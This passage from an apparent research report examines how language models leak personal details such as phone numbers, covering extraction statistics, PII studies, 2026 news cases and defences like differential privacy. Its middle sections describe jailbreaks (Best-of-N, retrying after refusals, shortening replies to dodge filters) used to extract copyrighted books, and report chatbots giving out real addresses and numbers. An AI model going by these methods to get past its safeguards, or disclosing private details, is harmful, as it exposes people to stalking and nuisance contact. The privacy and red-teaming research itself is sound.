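*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses the same kind of calculation to define extraction. It counts a passage as extractable if the probability that n queries produce it at least once is above a chosen threshold. The usual test checks only the output a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, so it misses passages that would come out on the third or tenth try. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), the 30-billion-parameter Llama 1 has a 35.2% chance of correctly completing a well-known quotation from *The Great Gatsby*. By the formula, five queries would produce it at least once 89% of the time, and ten queries 99%. This is a base model that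 doesn't refuse, so c is 1.

The calculation doesn't describe divergence attacks, which ask no question that the model could refuse.

### When asking again doesn't help

The formula assumes that queries are independent and have the same chance of success, but real attempts are often correlated. A model that always picks its most probable next token will normally give the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt reveals nothing new.

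An average can also hide large differences between people. A recall accuracy of 20% could mean that the model has a 20% chance of giving each person's number correctly, or that it always gives the correct number for one person in five and never for the rest. Asking 100 times per person would recover nearly every number in the first case, but still only one in five in the second.

Even memorized text can take too many queries to extract in practice. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Cooper and colleagues set the probability threshold for calling a 50-token passage memorized between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would therefore count as memorized, but an attacker sending a billion queries a second would need about 3,000 years on average to extract it.

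A phone number is much shorter, so the figures are less extreme. If a model gave Tarrowby's number once in a million answers, it would be right 10,000 times as often as a random ten-digit guess, but an attacker would still need about a million answers to see the number once.

An attacker would also have to recognize the correct number, because the formula counts a success whenever that number appears anywhere among the answers. Taking the most common answer, as Li and colleagues did in their voting test, works if the model gives the correct number more often than any wrong one. If r = 0.2 and the wrong answers are scattered over many numbers, the correct one would appear about 20 times in 100 answers and stand out. With r = 0.01, it would appear about once, like most of the wrong ones. If the model gives a colleague's number most often, more queries would make the attacker more confident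 in the wrong number.

### Books from four commercial models

The clearest test of a jailbreak combined with extraction on commercial chatbots is *Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, which recovered text from books rather than personal information. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave four aligned models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. If the reply roughly matched the real text, they kept asking the model to continue without giving it any more of the book. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

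Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used Best-of-N, a jailbreak that randomly changes the wording and spelling of a request and tries many versions until one works. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts. The table shows one run per model on the first Harry Potter book, and the costs cover only the continuation stage.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
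|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

The researchers extracted nearly the whole book from Claude with a jailbreak and no text without one. They recovered most of the book from Gemini and Grok without a jailbreak, so adding one could have helped little. How much a jailbreak helped depended on how much the model was refusing, as it did in Wang and colleagues' test of PIG on small models.

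Best-of-N itself repeats a request, altering it each time, so a low probability of compliance per attempt can add up to a high one over many attempts. The numbers of attempts in the table also depend on how accurately the model continued the book, because an attempt counted as successful only if the reply contained at least 60% of the expected text in one unbroken run. If the model complied but continued the book incorrectly, the attempt counted as a failure, just like a refusal.

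A jailbreak can also remove a model's refusal without getting it to reproduce the text. After a successful jailbreak with the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 kept writing about the same characters and events in its own words, and the researchers recovered no passage long enough to count.

None of the four models produced even a rough continuation of the openings of two other books, with or without the jailbreak. The models probably had nothing to recall from either book. One was a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and the other was *The Duchess War*, an older romance novel from the same collection as the famous books.

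GPT-4.1 always eventually refused to continue. With the Harry Potter book, it stopped at the end of the first chapter. However, it sometimes refused a request and later accepted the identical one. The researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. They also gave the model more of the real book this way, so the retries don't explain the whole gain.

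Safeguards outside the model were also only partly effective. The researchers had to limit the length of each reply to avoid triggering filters, and Gemini's recitation check sometimes withheld a reply. After adjusting the settings, they could usually continue, often for hundreds of queries.

The table overstates how much text this kind of attack usually recovers. Most of the runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and the researchers mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorized well. They also tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported their best runs, so they warn against ranking the models by these results. All four models are old by late 2026. The researchers told the companies about the attack in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems that December.

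### What carries over to a phone number

The result about refusals probably carries over best. If a chatbot refuses to give Tarrowby's number 99% of the time, and whether it refuses varies from one attempt to the next, someone with an automated script will soon get an answer. A privacy test that consists of one query per person would miss this if the chatbot refused.

The recovery rates for the Harry Potter text don't carry over to Tarrowby's phone number, because the text is repeated on the web far more often. An attacker extracting a book can also use each recovered passage as context for the next, which isn't possible with a single phone number.

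The text an attacker starts from also differs. Anyone can look up the first sentence of a famous novel, but someone who has the line before Tarrowby's number usually has the number too.

Finally, the researchers owned copies of the books, so they could tell whether a jailbreak had worked and when to stop. Someone looking for an unknown number can see that the model has stopped refusing, but cannot tell whether the number it gives is memorized or made up.

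### Repeated queries for Enron contact details

In *PII-Scope*, Nakka and colleagues measured how much repetition and better context improve the extraction of personal information. They tested GPT-J, a base model, on 308 Enron email addresses and on the phone numbers of 436 people from the same collection. They did not test aligned models, which they say an attacker would first have to jailbreak. The study therefore shows what extraction methods achieve when the model doesn't refuse.

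The table gives the share of details that the best single query recovered and the share that at least one of many queries recovered. The queries varied in wording, in the examples or context they included, or in the model's random choices.

| What the prompt contained | Queries per person | Emails: best single query | Emails: any query | Phones: best single query | Phones: any query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
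| Name | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Name and other people's details | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Name and text that preceded another person's detail | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| Text that preceded this person's detail | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% | 4.1% | 11.7% |

Repeating the query produced the largest gain for email addresses, more than fivefold, when the prompt contained only a name. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of repetition, because a single name-only query reached 3.9% in an earlier test in the same study, and the gain over that result is about 3.6-fold. The randomness that made the repeated answers differ may have made each one less accurate.

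Giving the model context helped about as much as repeating the query. One query with the text that preceded the address in the training data recovered 15.6% of addresses, compared with 14.0% for 256 queries with only a name.

These results also show that the simple formula can be badly wrong when applied to an average. If each query had a 2.6% chance of extracting any given address, 256 independent queries would recover 99.9% of the addresses, but the actual figure was 14.0%. So for most people, either these prompts had almost no chance of extracting the address, or the queries kept producing the same wrong answers.

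The phone number results need more caution. The fivefold rise from 1.6% to 8.2% may overstate the increase in leakage, because the chance of a lucky guess also grows with every query. If the model got the first six digits right by copying them from other Enron numbers and picked the last four at random, 768 different guesses per person would be enough to get 7.7% of people's numbers without having memorized any of them. Real guesses would do worse, since the model would repeat some and get the first six digits wrong in others. Still, the study has no comparison group of people outside the training data, so it is unclear how much of the 8.2% comes from memorization.

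The 11.7% in the last row is harder to explain by guessing, because it took only 256 queries. But the preceding text may contain similar numbers, as Luo and colleagues found for web pages.

In another test, the researchers used the addresses they had recovered to improve the next round of attacks. Over ten rounds, average recall accuracy rose from 4.0–7.3% to 8.3–10.5%, depending on the wording, with little gain after the fifth. This attack needed white-box access and assumed that the attacker could tell which answers were correct, to avoid feeding wrong addresses back into the attack. The researchers say such checking may be feasible for some kinds of detail.

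### Contact details from aligned models

Cheng, Meng and colleagues tested aligned models in *Effective PII Extraction from LLMs through Augmented Few-Shot Learning* (USENIX Security 2025). They say their method uses neither a jailbreak nor fine-tuning. Their prompts included real people's contact details as examples, which showed the model the task and gave it text resembling its training data.

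Whether this involved no jailbreak is debatable. In the main test, the prompt presented the examples as the assistant's own earlier replies, as if the model had already been giving out contact details. The multi-step jailbreak of 2023 also relied on a reply the researchers had written for the model. Cheng and colleagues cite work showing that examples alone can have the effect of a jailbreak.

In that test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the contact details of any lawyer, accountant, doctor or journalist, rather than those of particular people. They ran 500 queries per model and profession and checked the answers by searching the web. Of 8,000 queries, 3,912 (48.9%) produced details that matched a real person, at a cost of about 1.2 cents each. GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 65.6%, and GPT-3.5 the lowest, at 35.5%.

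Only 1,187 of the matches had the correct name, email address and phone number together. Some of the others had only a name and an email address, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may have inferred some of those addresses. A web match shows that a detail is real but doesn't prove that the model memorized it. Many of these people publish their contact details for work, so the 48.9% figure is weak evidence about private phone numbers.

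With accountants, GPT-4o's rate was 65.0% when the researchers gradually replaced the original examples with details that the model had produced and they had verified, compared with 24.2% when they kept the original examples throughout. They had tried to choose original examples that were not in the training data, so the result suggests that a model recalls more when the prompt resembles text it has learned.

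The gain from a stronger jailbreak can't be calculated because the failed queries include refusals, duplicates and invented details. But even if every GPT-4o query had succeeded, the rate would have been only about 1.5 times as high, so getting the model to answer was no longer the main obstacle for this kind of request.

The researchers also searched web archives for details they had first counted as wrong. They found 47 email addresses and 108 phone numbers. Of these, 37 email addresses and 90 phone numbers were on pages that are no longer accessible.

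### Looking for particular people

In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the details of named people. The table shows the models' recall accuracy on people from the Pile and from CC-News, a collection of news articles. The fuller prompts added a model-written description of the person and an email domain or area code.

| Model and source | Emails: name only | Emails: fuller prompt | Phones: name only | Phones: fuller prompt |
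|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Pile | 19.6% | 76.7% | 7.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4, Pile | 36.6% | 80.1% | 26.9% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5, CC-News | 4.8% | 84.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4, CC-News | 15.0% | 85.7% | 3.6% | 25.6% |

The 26.9% is the most worrying figure because it means GPT-4 correctly gave more than a quarter of the phone numbers from the Pile when asked by name. This is very hard to explain by guessing digits. By comparison, the same method with GPT-3.5 recovered at most 2.5% of the phone numbers from either the Enron emails or university websites.

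The choice of people tested probably explains part of the difference. The researchers searched the Pile for names that appeared with both an email address and a phone number, so they likely found many press officers and businesses whose details appear on many pages. They drew their examples from the same collections, so an example may sometimes have listed the same office number as the answer. A comparison with people outside the training data would have shown how often this happened.

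The figures for fuller prompts are less reliable. When a prompt included an email domain or area code, the researchers made sure the examples had the same one as the target, which gave away part of the answer. With such examples, one can guess many email addresses using a simple naming rule.

The fuller prompts also seem to have been tested on different groups of people. On Li and colleagues' 100 infrequent Enron addresses, the rate was 1% with a name only and 29.79% with a name and domain. A share of 100 people would be a whole percentage, so the 29.79% must come from a different number of people. The researchers may have dropped people who had no colleagues to serve as examples, and the remaining addresses would be easier to guess. The increase from 1% therefore doesn't cleanly measure what better context adds.

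### When a change of wording costs recall

So far, the calculation has treated c and r as separate, but a jailbreak that rewords or translates the request may raise c and lower r.

The October 2026 study by Nazare and colleagues gives an idea of how far r could fall. They tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, and don't describe any as chat versions. They gave each model one attempt at each of 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers, prompting it with 200 tokens of the web text that preceded the detail.

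With the original English text, GPT-J recovered 726 email addresses (15.5%) and 495 phone numbers (16.5%), and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 recovered 329 email addresses (7.0%) and 388 phone numbers (12.9%). The models recovered phone numbers at about the same rate as email addresses or at a higher rate. The researchers rank phone numbers as the least leaked type, which matches the raw counts for most of the models, but they tested fewer phone numbers than email addresses. Phone numbers may be hard to recover mainly because attackers seldom have the surrounding text. Fax numbers and other clues in the prompts could also have helped the models recover phone numbers in these tests.

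The researchers then had the prompts translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German. The table shows the results for French. It also shows how many of the models' completions contained a detail of the right type, correct or not.

| Model and detail | Correct in English | Correct in French | French completions containing such a detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, emails | 329 | 195 | 2,370 |
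| Llama 3.2 3B, phones | 388 | 111 | 2,108 |
| GPT-J, emails | 726 | 121 | 2,811 |
| GPT-J, phones | 495 | 18 | 1,547 |

The last column is close to a compliance rate and shows little about what leaked. GPT-J wrote something that looked like a phone number in about half of its French completions, but only about 1% of those completions had the right number. For Llama, the share with the right number was about 5%.

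Translation, used as a jailbreak, would have greatly reduced these models' recall. Llama kept 59% of its correct email addresses in French but only 29% of its phone numbers, and GPT-J, which was trained mainly on English, kept less than 4% of its phone numbers. The study covered only widely used languages, while jailbreaks often rely on rarer ones, where the loss could be larger.

Paraphrasing reduced recovery even more for email addresses and Twitter handles. English paraphrases recovered a quarter to a third as many as the original text, and paraphrases in another language recovered about a tenth as many. The results for phone numbers varied more and are based on small counts.

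If a jailbreak that rewords a request caused a similar loss, r would fall to between a quarter and a third of its former value, and the jailbreak would have to raise c three- or fourfold to make up for that loss. The jailbreak would easily be worthwhile against a chatbot that refuses 99% of requests. But if the chatbot already answers half of them, c can at most double, so the attacker would do better to ask plainly and repeat the question.

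## Do deployed chatbots give out personal details without a jailbreak?

Sometimes they do. In several cases from 2026, people asked a chatbot an ordinary question and received a real person's phone number or address. In the case with the clearest source, the chatbot seems to have found the details on the web. In others, a chatbot gave a private person's number as the contact for a business, and nobody has established where the number came from. None of these cases shows that a chatbot recalled a private number from its weights.

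### New Bing in 2023

Li and colleagues gave an early demonstration with Microsoft's New Bing, which combined an OpenAI model with the Bing search engine. They typed plain requests into its website, giving each person's name and organisation. The table compares New Bing's correct answers with those their most successful jailbreak got from ChatGPT, which had no search engine.

| Details requested | ChatGPT with a jailbreak | New Bing, plain request |
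|---|---|---|
| Academics' email addresses | 2 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Academics' phone numbers | 0 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Frequent Enron addresses | 52 of 88 | 17 of 20 |
| Infrequent Enron addresses | 0 of 100 | 3 of 20 |

The rows for academics show the effect of search most clearly, because the researchers asked both systems for the same details. They suspect that New Bing succeeded largely because of its search engine, since New Bing pointed to much the same websites as an ordinary Bing search. It could find an academic's own web page and read the email address there. One academic had written "[at]" instead of the @ sign to block address-harvesting programs, and New Bing changed it back to @.

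The Enron rows are harder to interpret because New Bing's correct answers may not have come from its search engine. New Bing found pages that hosted the Enron files, but most of the addresses weren't directly readable there. It may have guessed many of the 17 frequent addresses from the company's first.last pattern, which would also explain why it did so much worse with other domains.

Without naming anyone, Li and colleagues also asked New Bing to list people at an organisation and their email addresses. It got 14 of 21 right for two universities, all 21 for Enron and 3 of 10 for other domains. Better-known academics were more likely to appear. A spammer who doesn't care whose address they get could use such lists directly.

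### The reports of May 2026

On 13 May 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published an investigation by Eileen Guo into chatbots that give out people's real phone numbers. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026), published in Gizmodo, describes one of Guo's cases, in which a software developer in Israel started getting customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number.

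The callers presumably wanted a company, so Gemini's answer was wrong even though the number was real. The calls alone don't show where Gemini got the number. Novak writes that people assume such numbers come from training data, but Gemini could also have misread a web page or made up a number that happened to be his.

Guo's article also drew on research at the University of Washington. The university's Security and Privacy Research Lab reports in *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) that PhD student Yael Eiger and collaborators Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva are studying how people can use chatbots to find individuals' personal information. The lab gave no success rates for this ongoing work, so its announcement doesn't show how common such disclosures are.

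Novak then asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave one he had used for many years before moving abroad, and warned that it couldn't verify whether the number was still active. It also gave an old home address. Both details were in a PDF of a public-records request he had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016, and he thinks ChatGPT got them from there. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him one belonging to a different man with the same name.

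The other four chatbots refused to give his number. Grok refused even when he said it was a matter of life and death, and Claude refused when he said he had been given the number before and had forgotten it. Perplexity refused but gave out his username on the messaging app Signal. Gemini offered his public email addresses instead. When he gave it a number he shares freely and asked whose it was, it named him, which none of the others would do.

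ChatGPT's first answer was correct but out of date, and it probably came from retrieval. Novak would have needed to ask again with search switched off to find out whether the model had also memorized the number. His article includes no response from OpenAI. Giving out a home address from an old government document seems to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, which also covers private details found on the web.

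This was an informal test with one person, a journalist with a long public record. The four refusals are encouraging, but a chatbot that refuses once may answer on another attempt.

### The engineer who got a pharmacy's calls

*El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a case from Spain. In August 2026, a woman messaged a 39-year-old engineer on WhatsApp to demand a refund from an online pharmacy. When he told her he was a private individual, she sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact.

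He received at least eight such calls and messages by the end of October. People wanted to buy a used mountain bike, ask about an order of mangoes or find out where to bring a car for cleaning. Where he could confirm the source, it was usually Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian man who was looking for work as a cook and wanted to contact a restaurant.

According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), Google told the newspaper *El País* that the model might have made the number up (a hallucination). That summary includes no reply from OpenAI. Elia's *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (2026) describes two hypotheses but notes that the cause is still unknown.

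The first hypothesis is that the number once belonged to a business. The engineer has had it only since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the chatbots are picking up numbers that appear next to businesses on web pages. The second hypothesis, from José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, is that the models may have generated the number without any record of it. Models don't produce digits evenly, so they may invent some numbers far more often than others.

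It is very unlikely that this number came up eight times by chance. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, which leaves at least 100 million possibilities. If chatbots had invented 10 million of these numbers at random during those three months, the chance that any number at all would come up eight times would be only about one in 40,000. Either the models had a source for this number or something about its digits made them more likely to produce it.

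Two companies' models gave the same number. They may have learned it from a shared source, such as an old business directory, or training on similar text may have made both likely to produce certain digits. The published reports sensibly leave out the number, so readers can't judge whether it has an obvious pattern.

Radar Digital reported that an ordinary Google search for the number returned nothing. This makes a current web page a less likely source, but an old page could have disappeared after the companies copied it for training. In that case, the models would have memorized a real number and attributed it to the wrong owner. Researchers could learn more by asking both models many times for the phone numbers of invented businesses, with search on and off. If the engineer's number kept coming up with search off, it would have to come from the weights, but this wouldn't show whether the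 models had memorized it or merely tended to generate those digits.

The chatbots never told anyone whose number it was, so this case differs from one in which a stranger asks for a named person's number. The engineer got nuisance calls, and the callers revealed information about themselves. One woman's message showed her name and profile photo and described a gynaecological treatment she wanted.

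Petrini mentions similar cases in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026). Meta's WhatsApp assistant has given out a private individual's number instead of a company's, and Google's AI summaries have shown fake customer-service numbers that fraudsters had put on the web. In the second case, the system may have accurately copied a fraudulent source.

### Why search can expose more people than memorization

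A model is unlikely to memorize Ilse Tarrowby's phone number from a single recital programme. A chatbot with search can find the number if a search for her name turns up just one page that lists it, even a page published after the model was trained.

Subramani and colleagues' counts for the Pile amount to roughly one email address per 30,000 tokens and one North American phone number per 1.4 million. Given the text before each phone number, the largest model they tested reproduced 3 to 5% of the numbers. If that rate held for all of the roughly 280,000 phone numbers in the Pile, someone with the preceding text could recover 8,000 to 14,000 of them from the model. A search engine could find any that were still on a page it indexed.

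Newer training collections are much larger than the Pile. The one Meta used for Llama 3 is forty times the size and would contain about 11 million such phone numbers if they were equally common in it. The actual number may be lower, because developers often remove contact details before training. The Pile counts also include business numbers, so they don't show how many private people are affected.

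*Profiling for Pennies* measured what search adds. The researchers gave chatbots only the names and affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists and asked for a profile of each. They checked by hand whether each fact was true and about the right person. The table shows how often each model refused and what share of its facts were correct.

| Model | Refused, no search | Facts correct, no search | Refused, with search | Facts correct, with search |
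|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

GPT-4o got nothing right without search, so its correct answers with search almost certainly came from the web. The other three models still got more than 90% of their facts wrong, which means a search tool helps only if the system finds the right pages and reads them correctly.

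Doubao and Qwen refused most of the requests without search but none with it. The researchers conclude that these products lack safeguards for this use. Perhaps the models had learned to refuse questions about people but treated summarizing search results as a different task, though the study didn't test this. However, one research tool based on Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request.

These models are old by late 2026, and the researchers chose people with a lot of reliable information online. The results would probably be worse for Tarrowby, who has one recital programme online.

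*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026) tested four newer models with and without search, separating memory from search more carefully. Wen and Li created 822 fictional interviews based on public information about real people, removed the names and other direct identifiers, and told the models to work out who each interviewee was.

Search improved the results of all four. But three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees without it, compared with 47% to 48% for the five best set-ups. Memory therefore contributes a good deal to identifying people who already have a public profile. The interviewees had all introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. The task was also to recall a name from a description, and a name probably appears on many more pages than a private phone number.

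Search also helps attackers tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a problem when they extract information from a model's memory. Wen and Li had the models rate their confidence in each name. For the six strongest set-ups with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the models rated highly. Without search, Kimi K3's confident answers were still reliable, but it gave them for only 12% of the interviews instead of 39%. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search, and only 55% of the names in its top confidence category were correct, compared with 99% with search.

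Once a page is gone from the web, memorization is a greater danger than search, because search engines eventually stop finding the page but the weights of existing models don't change. Most of the phone numbers that Cheng and colleagues traced through web archives came from such pages.

### Who is most exposed

Models are most likely to memorize the details of people whose information appears on many pages, such as press officers and business owners, many of whom want strangers to contact them. A private person can face the same risk if dozens of directory sites copy their entry.

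A chatbot with web search can find personal details about someone who appears on only one page, especially if that page lists their name next to an address and phone number, as public records often do. Novak's request to the Federal Trade Commission was ten years old, and few people would ever have opened it. A regulator exposed the Enron employees in much the same way by publishing their emails. Leaked databases would carry the same risk once someone reposted them on an open website, but none of these studies measured how often chatbots draw on them.

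Others are exposed because a system confuses them with someone else. The second number ChatGPT gave Novak belonged to a man whose only connection to the request was his name. Someone whose phone number used to belong to a shop may get the shop's calls.

Disclosure can do the most damage when it reveals something sensitive that a person hasn't made public, such as a health condition or their sexual orientation. Some of the open models that Nakka and colleagues tested readily disclosed people's sexual orientation without a jailbreak. But the researchers asked only about public figures whose orientation was already public, so the result doesn't show how often models reveal it for private individuals.

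Models can also infer things that a person never wrote. *Profiling for Pennies* gives the example of a blogger who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on her commute, a traffic manoeuvre that suggests she lives in Melbourne. Removing names and phone numbers from the post wouldn't remove this clue. A similar inference about someone's health or sexuality could harm them even if it was wrong.

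### If the information was already public

One could object that a chatbot with search reveals nothing new and only saves people the trouble of searching. Novak points out that American cities used to distribute phone books listing nearly everyone's address and phone number. Most of New Bing's correct answers about academics were on university pages that anyone could open.

The usual reply is that information can be more or less public. *Profiling for Pennies* relies on the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information is used in a way that fits the setting where people shared it. Tarrowby put her number on the programme so that concertgoers could book a piano tuner. If a stranger combines it with her street from a planning application and her rehearsal times from a choir newsletter, they know both where she lives and when she is out, which no single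 page reveals.

The paper describes a similar chain that identifies the owner of an anonymous account. The owner posts a screenshot showing that a conference accepted their first paper, with the identifying details hidden. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the site shows which city it came from. The city has only one university, so the conference's public list of papers and authors is enough to find the owner's name.

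A patient human could follow the same chain, so automation mainly changes how much time and money it takes. In the study, human experts took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all of them correct. An agent that the researchers built on GPT-4o found about 70 facts in five minutes, and 92% of them were correct, although it refused to profile 30% of the people. The researchers put the agent's cost at under $3 per person. Ordinary GPT-4o with search offered only about eight facts per person, so the larger change comes from purpose-built tools.

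The researchers also surveyed 60 people about scenarios of this kind. Participants considered a profile assembled from many sources a significantly worse invasion of privacy than a single inferred fact. They disagreed widely about looking into public information, rating it anywhere from no invasion to a severe one. The survey was small, but it suggests that people object more consistently to the finished profile than to the searches that produce it.

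The objection is convincing for a university address or a shop's phone number, since the owners published them for strangers to use. It is weaker for Novak's old home address, which was public only because a letter to a government agency ended up online. OpenAI takes the same view in its rule against giving out such details.

*Profiling for Pennies* describes cases in which AI tools still produced profiles of users who had deleted their posts, and some of these profiles included phone numbers. The researchers reported the problems to the platforms. Some didn't reply, two asked for details, and only one said it intended to address them.

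## Which defences still work after a jailbreak?

Some defences still work after a jailbreak because they don't rely on the model's trained refusal, which the jailbreak defeats. If a developer removed Ilse Tarrowby's phone number from the training data, a jailbroken model has no memorized number to reveal. A separate program that checks the model's replies can also block the number when the model includes it in a reply.

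Removing personal information from the training data does nothing about details that a chatbot finds through search. Checks on replies cover those details too, but only where a company runs the model, because someone who downloads an open model can leave the checks out.

### Removing personal information before training

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions deduplication, which removes repeated copies of text, and filtering "to reduce personal information". The training text contains more than 10 trillion tokens, including pages from government sites, document-hosting services and community websites, as well as some users' conversations with OpenAI's products.

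The summary doesn't include a figure for how much personal information the filters catch. If this text contained North American phone numbers as often as the Pile does, it would have at least 7 million before filtering. A filter that missed 1% of them would leave at least 70,000.

Real filters may miss far more than that. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model that finds personal details in text, including text that developers are preparing for training. It uses the words around a phone number to try to flag the number only if it belongs to a private person.

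Published F1 scores for this filter differ widely. F1 combines the share of real details that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. According to the news report *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Systems Use It*, OpenAI measured 96% on a benchmark of synthetic text, and 97.43% after correcting the benchmark's labels. A separate evaluation on 32 datasets, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), found an average of 21.2% on text in the Latin alphabet. Email addresses were the easiest to detect, followed by phone numbers, account numbers, street addresses and names.

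Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Some of the 32 datasets label every name in a text, while the filter is supposed to leave public figures alone. Benchmarks can also contain doubtful labels. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026), a paper from Cisco, used a language model to relabel two benchmarks. In one of them, the new labels dropped 59% to 86% of the examples in five categories, such as passport and credit card numbers. Many of the dropped examples contained a string of characters with nothing nearby to show what it was. Two other language models reviewed a sample and agreed with the new labels only about 70% of the time, so many of these cases are debatable. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how many real phone numbers would remain in a web crawl after cleaning.

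De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions, and may do worse on text that isn't in English. None of its eight categories covers health conditions or sexual orientation. If it missed Tarrowby's name on a page about her illness, the diagnosis would stay in the training data with her name attached.

Deduplication helps because models memorize repeated text more readily. Anthropic deduplicates its training data, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But if fifty directory sites each describe Tarrowby in their own words, a program that removes copied text will leave most of those pages in the data. In the *Hubble* experiments, varied wording made it easier for models to recall a person's details from the name alone.

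### When removing one person's data exposes another's

Removing some people's details can make other people's easier to extract. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and collected every inserted address it produced.

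Next, they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on what was left, and ran the same 25,000 prompts. The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced new ones. They repeated the process, and the prompts kept producing addresses until the fourth update. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Retraining involves some randomness, which could change what a model memorizes. To check for this, the researchers trained five more models without deleting anything. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after deletions, so chance alone doesn't explain the effect.

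The newly exposed addresses had already been unusually probable in the first model. Borkar and colleagues think that model was close to revealing these addresses, and that deleting the most vulnerable addresses exposed the next most vulnerable ones. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) reported the same pattern in image classifiers. Removing the most vulnerable examples should have improved privacy by a factor of 15, but improved it by a factor of only 2.

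Adding people to the training data can also make a model more likely to reveal the addresses of those already in it. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the same pool of addresses. The model trained on half the pool revealed 57 addresses, and the model trained on all of it revealed 283. Some of the increase came from addresses that both models were trained on. In the most extreme case, adding other people's addresses made the original group's addresses about 7.5 times as likely to be revealed.

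These experiments used small models and one kind of detail, so the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is unknown. Deletion did stop the leaks under the prompts tested. But a company that deletes Tarrowby's number at her request would have to test the retrained model again, because the risk to everyone else may have changed.

### Differential privacy

Filtering depends on finding each personal detail. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one piece of training data can change the model, whether or not anyone has noticed that it is sensitive. The definition compares a dataset D with a dataset D′ that differs in one record:

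Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D contains Tarrowby's recital programme and D′ has that passage blanked out. M is the training process, which includes random choices, and S is any set of possible results, such as all models that complete her number correctly. The inequality limits how much more likely a result in S can be when the data includes her programme. A smaller ε makes the limit tighter, and δ is a tiny amount added to it. The same limit applies with D and D′ swapped.

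This guarantee still holds after a jailbreak because it applies to the model's weights. No prompt or fine-tuning can extract more about that passage than the limit allows, unless the attacker brings in the information from another source.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model in its open Gemma family. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. For each passage in a batch, the training program works out how the weights should change to make the passage more probable. It then caps the size of that change, combines it with the changes for the other passages and adds random noise. A rare phone number can't push the weights far, and the noise obscures its small effect. General patterns survive because many passages in a batch, which held about 518,000 on average, push the weights in the same direction.

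VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, training on one sequence can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the negligible δ. If an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the last four digits of Tarrowby's number, and her number appears in a single sequence, VaultGemma can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in 10,000.

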